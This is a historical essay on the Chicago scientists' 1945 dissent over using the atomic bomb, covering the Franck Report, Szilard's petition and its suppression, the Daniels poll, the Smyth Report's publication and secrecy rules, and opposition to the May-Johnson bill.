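Szilard says that Compton then appointed a committee under Franck to calm the uproar and organize the discussion. But according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), scientists formed the committee themselves after Compton told the laboratory what the Interim Committee had concluded. The Franck committee's seven members included Szilard, Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch. Rabinowitch wrote most of the report, which the committee finished on 11 June.

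By then the Interim Committee had met on 31 May and 1 June and recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning. Stimson had briefed Truman on 6 June. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) welcomed the committee's creation but discussed an unannounced attack as only "one possible way" to reveal the weapon. They probably did not know that the committee had already recommended one.

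The Franck Report argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most. The basic facts of nuclear power were common knowledge, Soviet physicists had understood them in 1940, and in peacetime the project's own staff would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. Buying up the world's uranium would not help, because a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. Building more bombs than anyone else would not help either, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American industry was concentrated in a few large cities. Apart from moving the cities, the only protection the report suggested was an international agreement, which depended on trust.

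The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack would be a mistake whether or not an international agreement on nuclear weapons was possible. If an agreement was possible, the attack might destroy the chance of one, since other countries would not trust a promise to abolish the bomb from a nation that had built it in secret and used it without warning. If an agreement was impossible, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", so the United States should put off revealing the bomb in any way and use the time to increase its lead.

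If an international agreement to prevent nuclear war seemed achievable, the Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The military could still drop it on Japan later, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved. The report also expressed doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist, since ordinary bombing would already have burned most of its large cities.

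The Chicago scientists were better informed about the arms race than Byrnes. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Their forecast of the bomb's power was much less accurate. They thought a weapon equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might exist in ten years, but the test in New Mexico reached roughly that force five weeks after the Franck Report. Scientists at Los Alamos had not been sure of the bomb's power either, but the Chicago scientists were cut off from the weapons work there and were arguing about a smaller bomb than the one the Army was about to use.

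Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that the Secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. In a covering letter, Compton urged Stimson to study the report but objected that it left out the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He also argued that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. Rabinowitch later remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists, who could write or travel to Washington but never got any reaction.

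### The Scientific Panel's answer

The Interim Committee had a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer. Some of their colleagues did not think these four could speak for everyone. Franck, Szilard, Wigner and others wrote to Stimson on 11 June asking him to add Urey, for his work on separating uranium. The Panel still had the same four members when it gave its advice five days later.

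Compton, Lawrence and two colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, reported on 16 June that scientists disagreed about how the bomb should first be used. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others wanted to save American lives through immediate military use, and thought this would also improve the prospects for peace. The four were closer to the second group. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They recommended telling not only Britain but also the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before it was used. They closed by saying that they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

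The official channel for dissent ran through Compton, who disagreed with the dissenters. He forwarded the Franck Report with a covering letter criticizing it, then sat on the Panel that advised against its main proposal.

On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the Panel. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, it again recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings. It also advised Truman to mention the weapon to his allies at the coming conference in Germany. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, sent him a memorandum on 26 June, five days after the committee's decision. Harrison reminded Stimson that some project scientists objected and outlined the main arguments of the Franck Report. It is uncertain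 whether Stimson ever read the report itself.

The other memorandum came from Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the committee. On 27 June he asked for a preliminary warning to Japan, so that the United States could keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". According to some accounts, he also argued his case to Truman in person. Bard later denied this, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

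A week later, on 4 July, Britain consented to the use of the weapon against Japan. Its representative gave the consent at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee, which coordinated atomic work among the Allies (Combined Policy Committee minutes, 1945). Stimson chaired the meeting and Groves attended.

### The petition and its drafts

By early July Szilard had concluded that he could not stop the government from using the bomb. The Franck Report had argued from American interests, but he wanted scientists to put their moral objections to an attack on record. The 3 July version of his petition, reprinted as *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it, including most of the leading physicists and many biologists, but hardly any chemists.

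Szilard also sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small. He reminded his colleagues that many of them blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their country's crimes. Those Germans would have risked their lives, he wrote, while American scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He added that secrecy increased their responsibility, because the public did not know there was a choice to make and only people inside the project could form an opinion about it.

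On the same day, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, looking for evidence against Szilard. Szilard had proposed secrecy to Cherwell, then F. A. Lindemann, in 1935, and the two had met in Washington in May 1943. If Szilard had revealed anything secret at that meeting, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell's reply of 12 July, printed in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, did not help Groves. Cherwell remembered that Szilard had worried about an arms race and complained about compartmentalization. But when asked about a point from their old work at Oxford, Szilard had refused to discuss it because he now worked for the American government. Cherwell called his security "good to the point of brusqueness".

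The absolute wording of the first petition put off some possible supporters. On 13 July a group of 18 signed a variant that would allow the bomb's use on three conditions: Japan had been offered terms that let it develop peacefully, it had been convincingly warned of a new weapon, and the Allies shared responsibility for the decision. Szilard then rewrote his own text as *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, and conceded that atomic attacks might be "an effective method of warfare". He asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the government had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibilities even then. Counts of the Chicago signatories vary from 67 to 70. They included Wigner, Bartky and the director of the biology division, as well as junior chemists, research assistants and a technician.

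The Army objected that the petition violated secrecy by disclosing that a bomb existed. Szilard wondered what the Army thought the scientists believed they were working on. He replied that the Constitution, which naturalized citizens like him had to study, protected the right to petition.

Wigner carried a copy of the petition to Clinton Laboratories, the research laboratory at Oak Ridge. Howard Gest, who signed as a young chemist and later searched the archives, gives the fullest account of what happened there in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. He found 67 names under a separate Oak Ridge text, which asked Truman to have the bomb's powers described and demonstrated so that Japan could reconsider before the United States used it "without restriction". It did not ask him to renounce the bomb or publish surrender terms. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science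 & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the military then stopped the petition from circulating, on the grounds that it implied that a usable bomb existed.

A counter-petition at Oak Ridge argued that men at the front were part of the nation too and were entitled to any weapon that could save "even a handful of American lives". It also complained that the original petition had endangered the project's security.

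Nobody at Los Alamos signed the petition, because Teller had a copy but never circulated it. The laboratory's staff, who knew most about the weapon, therefore had no chance to put their views on record. Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating it by arguing that scientists knew too little to meddle in political pressure of that kind, and that he was ashamed of having listened. According to some accounts, Oppenheimer forbade the petition outright, but Gest found only that he dissuaded Teller. The historian Martin Sherwin saw evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along, which would mean he invented his regret later.

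### The July poll

Compton wanted his own measure of opinion, and asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, to take a poll. According to *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), Daniels gave a secret sheet to eight section chiefs, who showed it to some members of their groups. Each person chose the option closest to their own view and put its number in an envelope, and Daniels had the sheets collected and destroyed. He left out the Argonne Laboratory and the patent division, and about two thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. His memorandum gives the date as Thursday, 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. Ptak, a dealer in scientific books, places the poll before the bomb test of 16 July, so the most likely date is Thursday, 12 July.

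| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way most effective for a prompt Japanese surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
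| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The result depends on what "military demonstration in Japan" meant. A voter could have understood it as an explosion over empty ground, an attack on an isolated base, or even the destruction of one city followed by a pause. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer, correctly added the poll's first two options and concluded that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News and World Report* added the second and third, also correctly, and found that 72 percent wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender.

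The poll's results are clearer at the ends of the scale, where only 15 percent chose the option that left everything to military judgment and only 13 percent wanted no military use in the war. The poll did not ask about publishing the surrender terms first, the main demand of Szilard's final petition, so it can't show how many scientists agreed with him.

### From Compton to Stimson's files

Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the petition through official channels. On 19 July he gave it to Compton in an envelope addressed to the President and asked that only the person authorized to open the President's mail open it. Compton passed it to Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on 25 July with the other petitions and the poll.

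Nichols recommended sending the papers to the President "with the proper comments", to help keep scientists with political ideas within proper channels. He also claimed that, contrary to Szilard's hopes, the papers as a whole generally supported the existing plans. Groves kept them for a week. His office delivered them to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Harrison put them in a secret file, where Gest later found the envelope roughly torn open and without any official receipt mark.

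In May 1946 Gordon Arneson, the secretary of the Interim Committee, recorded why officials had seen no useful purpose in sending the papers on. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the President was out of the country. Arneson mentioned only Truman's absence, though several accounts add that Stimson was in Europe too. Gest notes that Stimson had returned on 30 July. The argument about the Panel was weak, because the signers had not chosen its members and at least some signers had tried to change its membership.

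### What the protesters could not know

Secrecy weakened the protest most obviously by limiting how many people could join it, since most of the workforce did not know about the bomb.

Secrecy also kept the signers from knowing what officials were debating. On 13 June Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State and a former ambassador to Japan, told Truman that the war would last longer unless the United States promised to preserve the emperor. Army planners replied that softening the demand for unconditional surrender could prolong the war or lead to a compromise peace. On 18 June Truman and the military chiefs discussed the planned invasion of Japan and its likely casualties. In mid-July American codebreakers read cables showing that the emperor wanted Soviet help to end the war but his foreign minister still rejected unconditional surrender.

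The petition of 17 July touched on this dispute. Szilard asked the government to publish its terms and assure the Japanese of a peaceful life in their homeland, but he did not mention the emperor, whose future officials disagreed about. The Franck Report had a similar gap. It granted that a surprise attack might save American lives but had no casualty estimates to weigh against the danger of an arms race, and Compton criticized it on this point.

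So the claim is right about Japan but wrong about the arms race, which the scientists knew more about than the officials did. Looser rules inside the Manhattan Project would have helped the scientists only a little, because the decoded cables and invasion plans were military secrets that no laboratory would have received. The information would not have settled the matter either, since officials who had all of it still disagreed, and historians still argue about what the cables meant.

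### Whether delivery would have mattered

Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, suggests that the bombings might not have happened if the Truman administration had heeded the Franck Report. That is almost true by definition, but it is much less likely that getting the scientists' papers to the President would have led the administration to heed them.

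The main arguments reached people close to Truman but did not change the decision. Byrnes read Szilard's memorandum in May, before the Interim Committee made its recommendation. The Panel described the case for a demonstration in June, and Harrison repeated the scientists' objections to Stimson. Bard made part of the same case as a member of the committee, with access to naval information that no one in Chicago had, but he also failed. The Met Lab's scientists were easier to ignore because they were at a distance from the remaining work. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that their main task was over, which gave them more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues elsewhere had.

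Truman would also have had the Panel's advice to weigh against the petition. Its four members were among the country's most eminent physicists and understood the weapon as well as anyone alive. They had attended the Interim Committee's discussions and heard their colleagues' objections, and they still endorsed its use, so a President looking for scientific approval already had it. Their support deserves less weight on whether Japan would surrender without the bomb being used, because they disclaimed military expertise and did not assess Japan's condition.

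By August the petition's main condition had also become easier to dismiss. On 26 July the Allies published their terms for Japan in the Potsdam Declaration, and the Japanese government did not accept them. Truman could have argued that he had published terms and Japan had refused them, though Szilard could have objected that the terms were not detailed enough, because they included nothing about the emperor or the atomic bomb.

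The Szilard petition almost certainly would not have changed Truman's mind, even if it had reached him. Clark Clifford, an adviser to Truman, wrote that nobody ever gave the President a full-scale argument for a demonstration, because he was abroad or at sea for most of the time between the test and Hiroshima. But Clifford also reported that Truman had considered a demonstration and decided that it would not be enough. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for a petition to stop it. Gest agrees, though he still regrets that the petition never reached Truman. Delivery would at least have put the scientists' dissent in front of the man responsible for the decision.

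### Keeping the protest secret

After Hiroshima, the Army could no longer say that the petition revealed the existence of a bomb. On 11 August Szilard told the Army's engineer in Chicago that he would treat the text as unclassified from the evening of 13 August unless someone pointed out a military secret in it. He offered it to the journal *Science*, but on 25 August he had to telegraph that he could not release it. Soon afterwards the Manhattan District asked him to mark it secret again.

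Szilard demanded a written explanation and received a three-page letter stamped "Secret". As he remembered it, the officer said he could not know what Groves was thinking, but assumed that readers might conclude that there had been dissension in the project, which might have slowed the work. Szilard complained in a letter to Hutchins that the District's definition of "Secret" covered information that might injure "the prestige of any governmental activity", which went well beyond the Espionage Act. The District also claimed that publication would violate his employment contract with the university, and he asked Hutchins whether the university agreed. Szilard was willing to be discreet while the government sought an international agreement, and he had opposed releasing technical information, but he insisted that scientists' restraint must be voluntary.

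Nichols warned Szilard that the secrecy rules still applied after the end of the fighting. Szilard could disclose only what official releases already contained, and Nichols told him that "loose talk and speculation" endangered the nation's future and "must be controlled".

The Franck Report came out sooner, with changes. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify it, as part of the scientists' campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he edited, published it in May. Wellerstein compared the versions in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012) and found that the Army had required eight changes. Some concerned technical matters, such as references to thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. The censor also changed "a million times more destructive" to a thousand times, possibly to avoid hinting at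 the hydrogen bomb.

Other cuts were political and removed nothing that could have helped anyone build a bomb. The censor deleted a sentence warning that a surprise attack could destroy the chance of an agreement, and another urging the government to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range policy. The Franck Report had said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", but the published text referred to considerations of military tactics. Someone crossed out one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could read it only in 2014, when he examined an original copy. It expressed the fear that early, unannounced use might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though he is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

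The petition remained officially classified for longer, until September 1958, although the pacifist A. J. Muste had told the *Bulletin* in June 1946 that the War Department seemed willing to let the signers publish it. In the meantime somebody compiled two lists that graded the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published this information alongside the petition, concludes that the Army used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but the lists do not show how anyone used them. Few signers worked on weapons after the war. Many could not get a clearance, and others did not want to do such work.

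The National Archives exhibited a sheet of the petition in 1989 and said that 70 scientists had signed, a count that left out everyone at Oak Ridge. Szilard's papers contain the Oak Ridge counter-petition, but Gest found no evidence that he ever learned how many people there had taken his side.

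## The Smyth Report and the limits of public speech, August 1945

The War Department published the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It was the fullest of the official releases when Nichols told Szilard that he could disclose only what those releases already contained. Wellerstein (2017) writes in *The Smyth Report* that he knows of no other case in which a government published a history of a secret weapon within days of first using it. The Army published the report partly to inform the public and partly to protect the secrets that it left out.

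### The commission

Henry Smyth chaired the physics department at Princeton and had been an associate director of the Met Lab. In his 1962 article *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, he recalls that he discussed a public report with Compton and Conant in the fall of 1943 and received the assignment the following March. The work exempted him from compartmentalization, so he could visit the sites, read their documents and question their scientists. Before that, he had belonged to research groups that could not communicate with one another. *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025) quotes his joke about "not being legally allowed to talk to myself". He wrote the report in a Princeton office with barred windows and an armed guard.

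In early 1944, officials began a publicity program with two parts, the Smyth Report and a set of press releases. They expected that releasing some information would make it easier to keep the rest secret, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an Energy Department account. Bush and Conant also thought the country could not make sensible decisions about atomic energy without some basic facts.

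Groves's reasons came from experience. When he tried to ban all news of Hanford from the local press, reporters who got nothing from the Army dug up a good deal on their own. He found that reporters were usually satisfied if the Army gave them a little. He also told Smyth to name more people, because he feared that scientists and contractors who received no credit would claim it in public and give away secrets by doing so. Smyth found it curious that the idea appealed both to those who wanted to release as much as possible and to those who wanted to release as little.

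### The release rules

Smyth planned to write the whole story first and cut the secret parts once someone had decided what they were. On 21 May 1945, Groves sent him written rules that Smyth and Tolman had drafted and Conant had approved. They were the first criteria for declassifying information about the bomb.

Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* reproduces the rules in full. A fact could be published only if it was important for understanding the project as a whole or would help American scientists in their work. It also had to meet at least one of two safety conditions. The first was that competent scientists already knew it, or could guess it from existing knowledge and the news that the project had succeeded. The second was that it had no real bearing on making bombs, or that 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in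 a well-equipped college laboratory. Quist reads the rules as requiring both conditions, but their text joins the two with "or". Nothing about the actual construction of a bomb could be published.

The rules reflected the fact that using the bomb would itself reveal a great deal. Physicists in several countries had known the principles since 1940 but did not know whether a practical weapon was possible. Hiroshima showed that it was, which Smyth later called "the great disclosure". On 31 July someone tightened the wording slightly, so that a fact qualified only if scientists "will surely" deduce it, not if they simply could. Smyth received the rules as orders, and Tolman checked the final draft against them paragraph by paragraph.

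### The decision to publish

Stimson took up the question on 1 August. He found the draft of about 200 pages too long to read, so he went over an outline with Groves and two civilian aides, Harrison and Harvey Bundy. He wrote in his diary that day that the aim was "to backfire reckless statements by independent scientists" once the bomb had been used (transcribed in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). All the officials would have preferred to publish nothing if they could have been sure of controlling such statements. But Stimson was impressed that Groves, whom he considered very conservative, had decided that a careful official account was "the lesser evil". The Chicago and Oak Ridge petitions reached Stimson's office the same day.

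The British also had to consent. James Chadwick, who led their scientists on the project, at first could not understand why the Americans wanted to publish such a document, and he was alarmed when he read it. Groves and Conant persuaded him that a report of this kind might be necessary to protect the essential facts. Britain's account of its own share in the work, published on the same day as the American release, is in H.M. Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945).

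Truman made the final decision on 9 August. Bush recalled in his memoirs that the President listened to both sides, stared at the ceiling, said he regretted having to make such decisions, and ordered the release. The War Department gave copies to the press on 11 August for radio broadcasts that night and newspapers the next morning, so some accounts date the release to the 11th and others to the 12th.

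Most accounts put the Army's first printing at about 1,000 copies. The collector Michael Zinman disputes this in a letter responding to Graham. He says that the figure began as a bibliographer's guess, and that the physicist Arnold Kramish told him of three runs of 2,000 copies each. Princeton University Press then printed 60,000 copies for bookstores in September and sold almost 127,000 over the following decades. At Oak Ridge, where most workers had not known during the war what their plants made, the employee welfare organization sold 8,000 copies.

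Secrecy affected even the report's title. Groves thought the words "Atomic Bombs" were too revealing to print on the cover before the release, so the Army made a rubber stamp to add them at the last moment. In the rush, almost nobody used the stamp, and the long subtitle became the official title.

### A boundary for speech

Groves wrote in the foreword that the volume contained all the pertinent scientific information that the government could safely release. He told readers not to ask project members for more, and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained additional information without authorization would face "severe penalties under the Espionage Act". Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people had worked on the project. They could now talk about any fact that appeared in the report, but had to assume that everything else about the project was still secret.

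This let scientists explain fission to a newspaper or a town meeting without asking an Army officer to approve each sentence. But the penalty for mentioning a fact the report left out appeared to be the same whether it had been omitted because it would help a foreign bomb program, because Smyth had found it uninteresting, or because it embarrassed somebody.

Later in August, leading project scientists met in Chicago to discuss what they could say in public, and nobody was sure what was allowed beyond the official releases. Truman had ordered that no new information be released. Wellerstein explains in a comment under *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) that Groves was content with this while he expected Congress to pass a law soon. Groves did not ask scientists to draw up a general declassification policy until November.

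The limits on speech also affected physicists who had never worked on the bomb. Mark Goodman, another of Graham's correspondents, describes a University of Pennsylvania group that had spent the war on radar and sonar. The group held seminars to work out the physics behind the Smyth Report and submitted the result as a book in 1946. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and the group dropped its discussion of implosion under pressure. The physicists had arrived at that subject on their own, starting from the report, which the government had published to satisfy such curiosity.

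### The bomb as a work of physics

The Smyth Report surveys nuclear physics up to 1940, describes how the government organized the project, and explains the principles of the reactors and of the methods for separating uranium-235. It leaves out most of what engineers had to solve to make those principles work. For example, it explains at some length the physics of separating uranium by pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers, but not how to make the barriers. The chapter on Los Alamos barely goes past April 1943, and Wellerstein counts only two paragraphs on Hanford, which took a fifth of the project's resources.

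The rules produced much of this imbalance. In a letter to Oppenheimer in April 1945, Smyth reported that Groves wanted to remove the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because ordinary scientists could not do that work without materials they could not obtain. Basic nuclear physics could stay, since any good university department could rediscover it. Oppenheimer sent back corrections, many on the history of implosion, and the censors cut nearly everything he had corrected.

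The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose 2008 dissertation is the main study of the report, adds that Smyth was a physicist and found physics the most interesting part. Wellerstein thinks readers of her work have given this point too little weight, since physicists also held most of the project's leading positions. But physicists were a minority of the workforce. At Los Alamos in August 1944, the physics divisions had about 20 percent of the staff, chemistry 22 percent, and engineering and ordnance 28 percent. For years after the report came out, chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters. Schwartz argues that people still think of the bomb as the achievement of a few physicists because later histories repeated his emphasis.

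A third, weaker explanation came from the historian Jimena Canales, who suggested in *The Atlantic* in 2017 that officials had played down chemistry so that the public would not associate the bomb with poison gas. Wellerstein answers that no document connects this worry to the writing of the report, which was final by 31 July. Officials became anxious about the comparison only when Japanese reports of radiation sickness appeared in late August. The one passage that looks like a response to such fears is a late addition, written for journalists, explaining that the bombs had exploded too high to leave much radioactivity on the ground. It was probably a response to a newspaper story of 8 August that Hiroshima would be contaminated for seventy years.

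Graham calls the book a misinformation campaign so successful that people still believe its story. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel replied that everything in it was accurate and that its purpose was to show what was secret and what was not. Von Hippel is right about the accuracy, and Smyth warned in his preface that secrecy had affected "both the detailed content and general emphasis". But readers could not tell from the warning what was missing, and Groves had threatened to prosecute the people who could have corrected the account.

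### Informed citizens and the missing dissent

The Smyth Report was published as *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Its preface begins, "The ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens". Smyth did not expect the average citizen to understand how a bomb worked, so he wrote for scientists and engineers, who could explain it to everyone else. In the closing passage, which the University of Utah quotes, he wrote that the people of a free country should debate such questions and decide them through their representatives, and he gave this as one reason for publishing.

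The government asked scientists to teach the public about fission while it kept their advice about the bomb secret. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* reported that Szilard had wanted secrecy in 1939, but the public could not read his 1945 case against using the bomb.

The release rules do not explain this omission. The Franck Report's political argument had no real bearing on the production of bombs, and it was arguably important for understanding the project. Timing explains part of the omission, because Szilard finished his last petition on 17 July and Smyth's preface is dated 1 July. But the Franck committee had finished on 11 June, and officials were still adding sentences about radioactivity in August. The omission most likely happened because Smyth had been commissioned to write a technical history, and the officials who approved it hoped to preempt the scientists' opinions and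 did not want to print them.

Smyth included critical remarks about the choice of the Los Alamos site in his draft because he wanted some record that people had held such views. He expected the censors to delete the remarks, and they did.

In 1962 Smyth argued that the postwar debate on civilian control of atomic energy could hardly have taken place if the public had known less. This is plausible, since Congress could not have written a law for an industry it knew nothing about. The report was much less useful for judging the decision to bomb Hiroshima.

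### The critics and the Soviet readers

In 1947 Lewis Strauss called the publication of the Smyth Report "a serious breach of security." He was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army. Dwight Eisenhower complained as President-elect in 1952 that the report had given away too much, including the exact locations of the plants. Szilard, who had opposed releasing technical information, attacked it as early as September 1945. Wellerstein thinks he did so mainly to criticize Groves.

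The more serious objection was that the report revealed which methods of producing bomb material had worked. Groves kept the details secret but let Smyth name these methods because he thought newspapers would soon identify them anyway. Critics replied that a country starting its own program would discover the details as it went along, and that it most needed to know which methods were dead ends. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist in the French nuclear program, called the report invaluable for this reason. He still thought publishing it had been wise, since complete silence would have led to leaks.

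In 1962, Smyth conceded that continued secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two, but he did not think this very important. He reasoned that any large industrial country could have built a bomb once it knew that one was possible, and that the Soviet Union had developed a hydrogen bomb quickly even though the United States had never officially published anything about how to make one. The discovery of spies in the project removed his last doubts. Fuchs and Hall had given Moscow the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which was far more than the report contained.

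The argument about spies is strong for the Soviet leadership but does not cover the engineers. Only a few trusted people could see stolen documents, but anyone could read a published book. Soviet printers had set a Russian translation in type by mid-November 1945, and a railway publishing house issued it on 30 January 1946. About 30,000 copies went out, many to scientists and engineers in the bomb program, who consulted it when they ran into certain obstacles. One copy reached a labor camp, where the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read it, and he later lectured on it to his cellmates in a Moscow prison.

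The translators also noticed a sentence that the Americans had hoped to remove quietly. It appeared in the August printing and disclosed that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which by-products of fission hinder the chain reaction, had nearly kept the Hanford reactors from running. Groves considered this a borderline secret, and the Princeton edition left the sentence out. When Kramish examined the Russian version in 1948, he found that the translators had worked mainly from the Princeton edition but had included the missing sentence word for word. Somebody in the Soviet Union had compared the two printings and could see from the deletion which sentence the Americans regretted. The sentence also remained in the British edition of 1945, and the United States Government Printing Office printed it again in 1947.

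## The scientists' campaign against the May-Johnson bill, 1945–1946

Groves expected Congress to replace the wartime secrecy rules soon, and the War Department had been working on a law since before Hiroshima. Its proposal became public on 3 October 1945 as the May-Johnson bill. Scientists from the wartime laboratories campaigned against it, and Truman withdrew his support within months.

### The War Department's draft

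Bush and Conant had prepared an outline during 1944 and 1945. Kenneth Royall, a brigadier general, and William Marbury, a Baltimore lawyer employed by the War Department, turned it into a bill. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the secrecy rules, lists several rival claims about who wrote the first draft. John Lansdale, the chief security officer on Groves's staff, said around 1985 that he had written it in Groves's office. He was recalling events from forty years earlier, but the Army certainly helped with the drafting, because two lieutenants from the Manhattan District, both lawyers, assisted Royall and Marbury.

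On 19 July 1945, the day Szilard handed his petition to Compton, the Interim Committee (1945) discussed the draft bill. The bill proposed a commission of nine members, including two Army and two Navy officers. The committee wanted to pay members a daily fee instead of a salary, to protect the positions from political pressure. A salaried administrator would run the organization. Groves thought the administrator should follow general rules without needing the commission's approval for each decision.

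Bush and Conant wanted only civilians on the commission. Royall replied that Congress would probably act faster if the membership reflected the military importance of the subject. Conant worried about the commission's powers over research, and suggested letting universities experiment freely with material up to a fixed quantity. Bush thought the censorship and security provisions were too broad. He wanted the law to permit any publication that did not endanger national security, and the others generally agreed that the United States might lose its lead if the rules were too restrictive. The drafters heard these objections eleven weeks before the public saw the bill, and scientists raised much the same ones in October.

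Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill at the War Department's request. It kept the part-time commission, gave it wide powers over materials, plants and research, and let it write its own security rules. Serving military officers could sit on the commission or hold the administrator's post. According to *The Manhattan Project*, violating the security rules could bring ten years in prison and a fine of $100,000.

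The part-time commission suited Bush, who, according to the National Academy of Sciences, wanted to insulate scientists from political pressure. But commissioners who met only occasionally would have depended heavily on the administrator. If the administrator had been a general, the Army could have kept much of its wartime control under a nominally civilian body.

### Why senior scientists accepted it

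Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings. TIME's *International Terribly More Terrible* reported that Oppenheimer supported it half-heartedly in Congress. He accepted that some enforced secrecy was necessary, but said total control should not be the "pattern for the future". He also called the gossip of scientists "the lifeblood of physics".

There was a practical case for passing even a flawed law quickly, because it would have created a body that could tell scientists which subjects were off limits. The Army had told Joseph Kennedy, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, that he could do nothing connected with the bomb, but it had not told anyone which subjects that covered. TIME's *The atom bomb ended the war and changed the world* described American atomic science as in the doldrums for such reasons.

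Senior scientists could also expect to influence how the commission used its powers. In *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a history of the atomic scientists' movement, Drueding (2004) notes that Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence, Conant and Compton stayed out of the movement and already had influence as government advisers. A junior physicist at Oak Ridge had no such influence and would have had to rely on the text of the bill.

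Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected that the bill would continue military control of nuclear research. They had tolerated this control during the war but wanted to exchange results freely again in peacetime. They particularly resented the penalties, which would have applied to people whose ordinary work was discussing such results. Opposition also developed at Los Alamos, even though its wartime director supported the bill.

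### The end of the silence

Scientists had begun to organize before the May-Johnson bill was introduced. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago formed at the Met Lab in September 1945. Its members included Franck, Szilard, Seaborg and Daniels, who had run the July poll, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the atomic scientists of Chicago records 1943-1955* (2007). Similar associations formed at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and a petition at Clinton Laboratories reportedly gathered more than a hundred signatures.

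For about two months these groups said almost nothing in public. Szilard later wrote that the War Department had asked them "to exercise the greatest possible reserve". Drueding traces the order to Groves and thinks that Oppenheimer and Compton probably passed it on. She says this restraint ended on 3 October, when the War Department released the bill. The limits on technical disclosure remained in force, but people could argue about the bill's prison terms or the powers of an administrator without using secret documents.

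TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that a few scientists talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. But the campaign relied mostly on lawful methods. Scientists wrote to members of Congress, visited them in Washington, gave interviews and spoke to citizens' groups. The Chicago association enlisted Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he argued that the government could not support a bill that amounted to a judgment about how best to carry out research.

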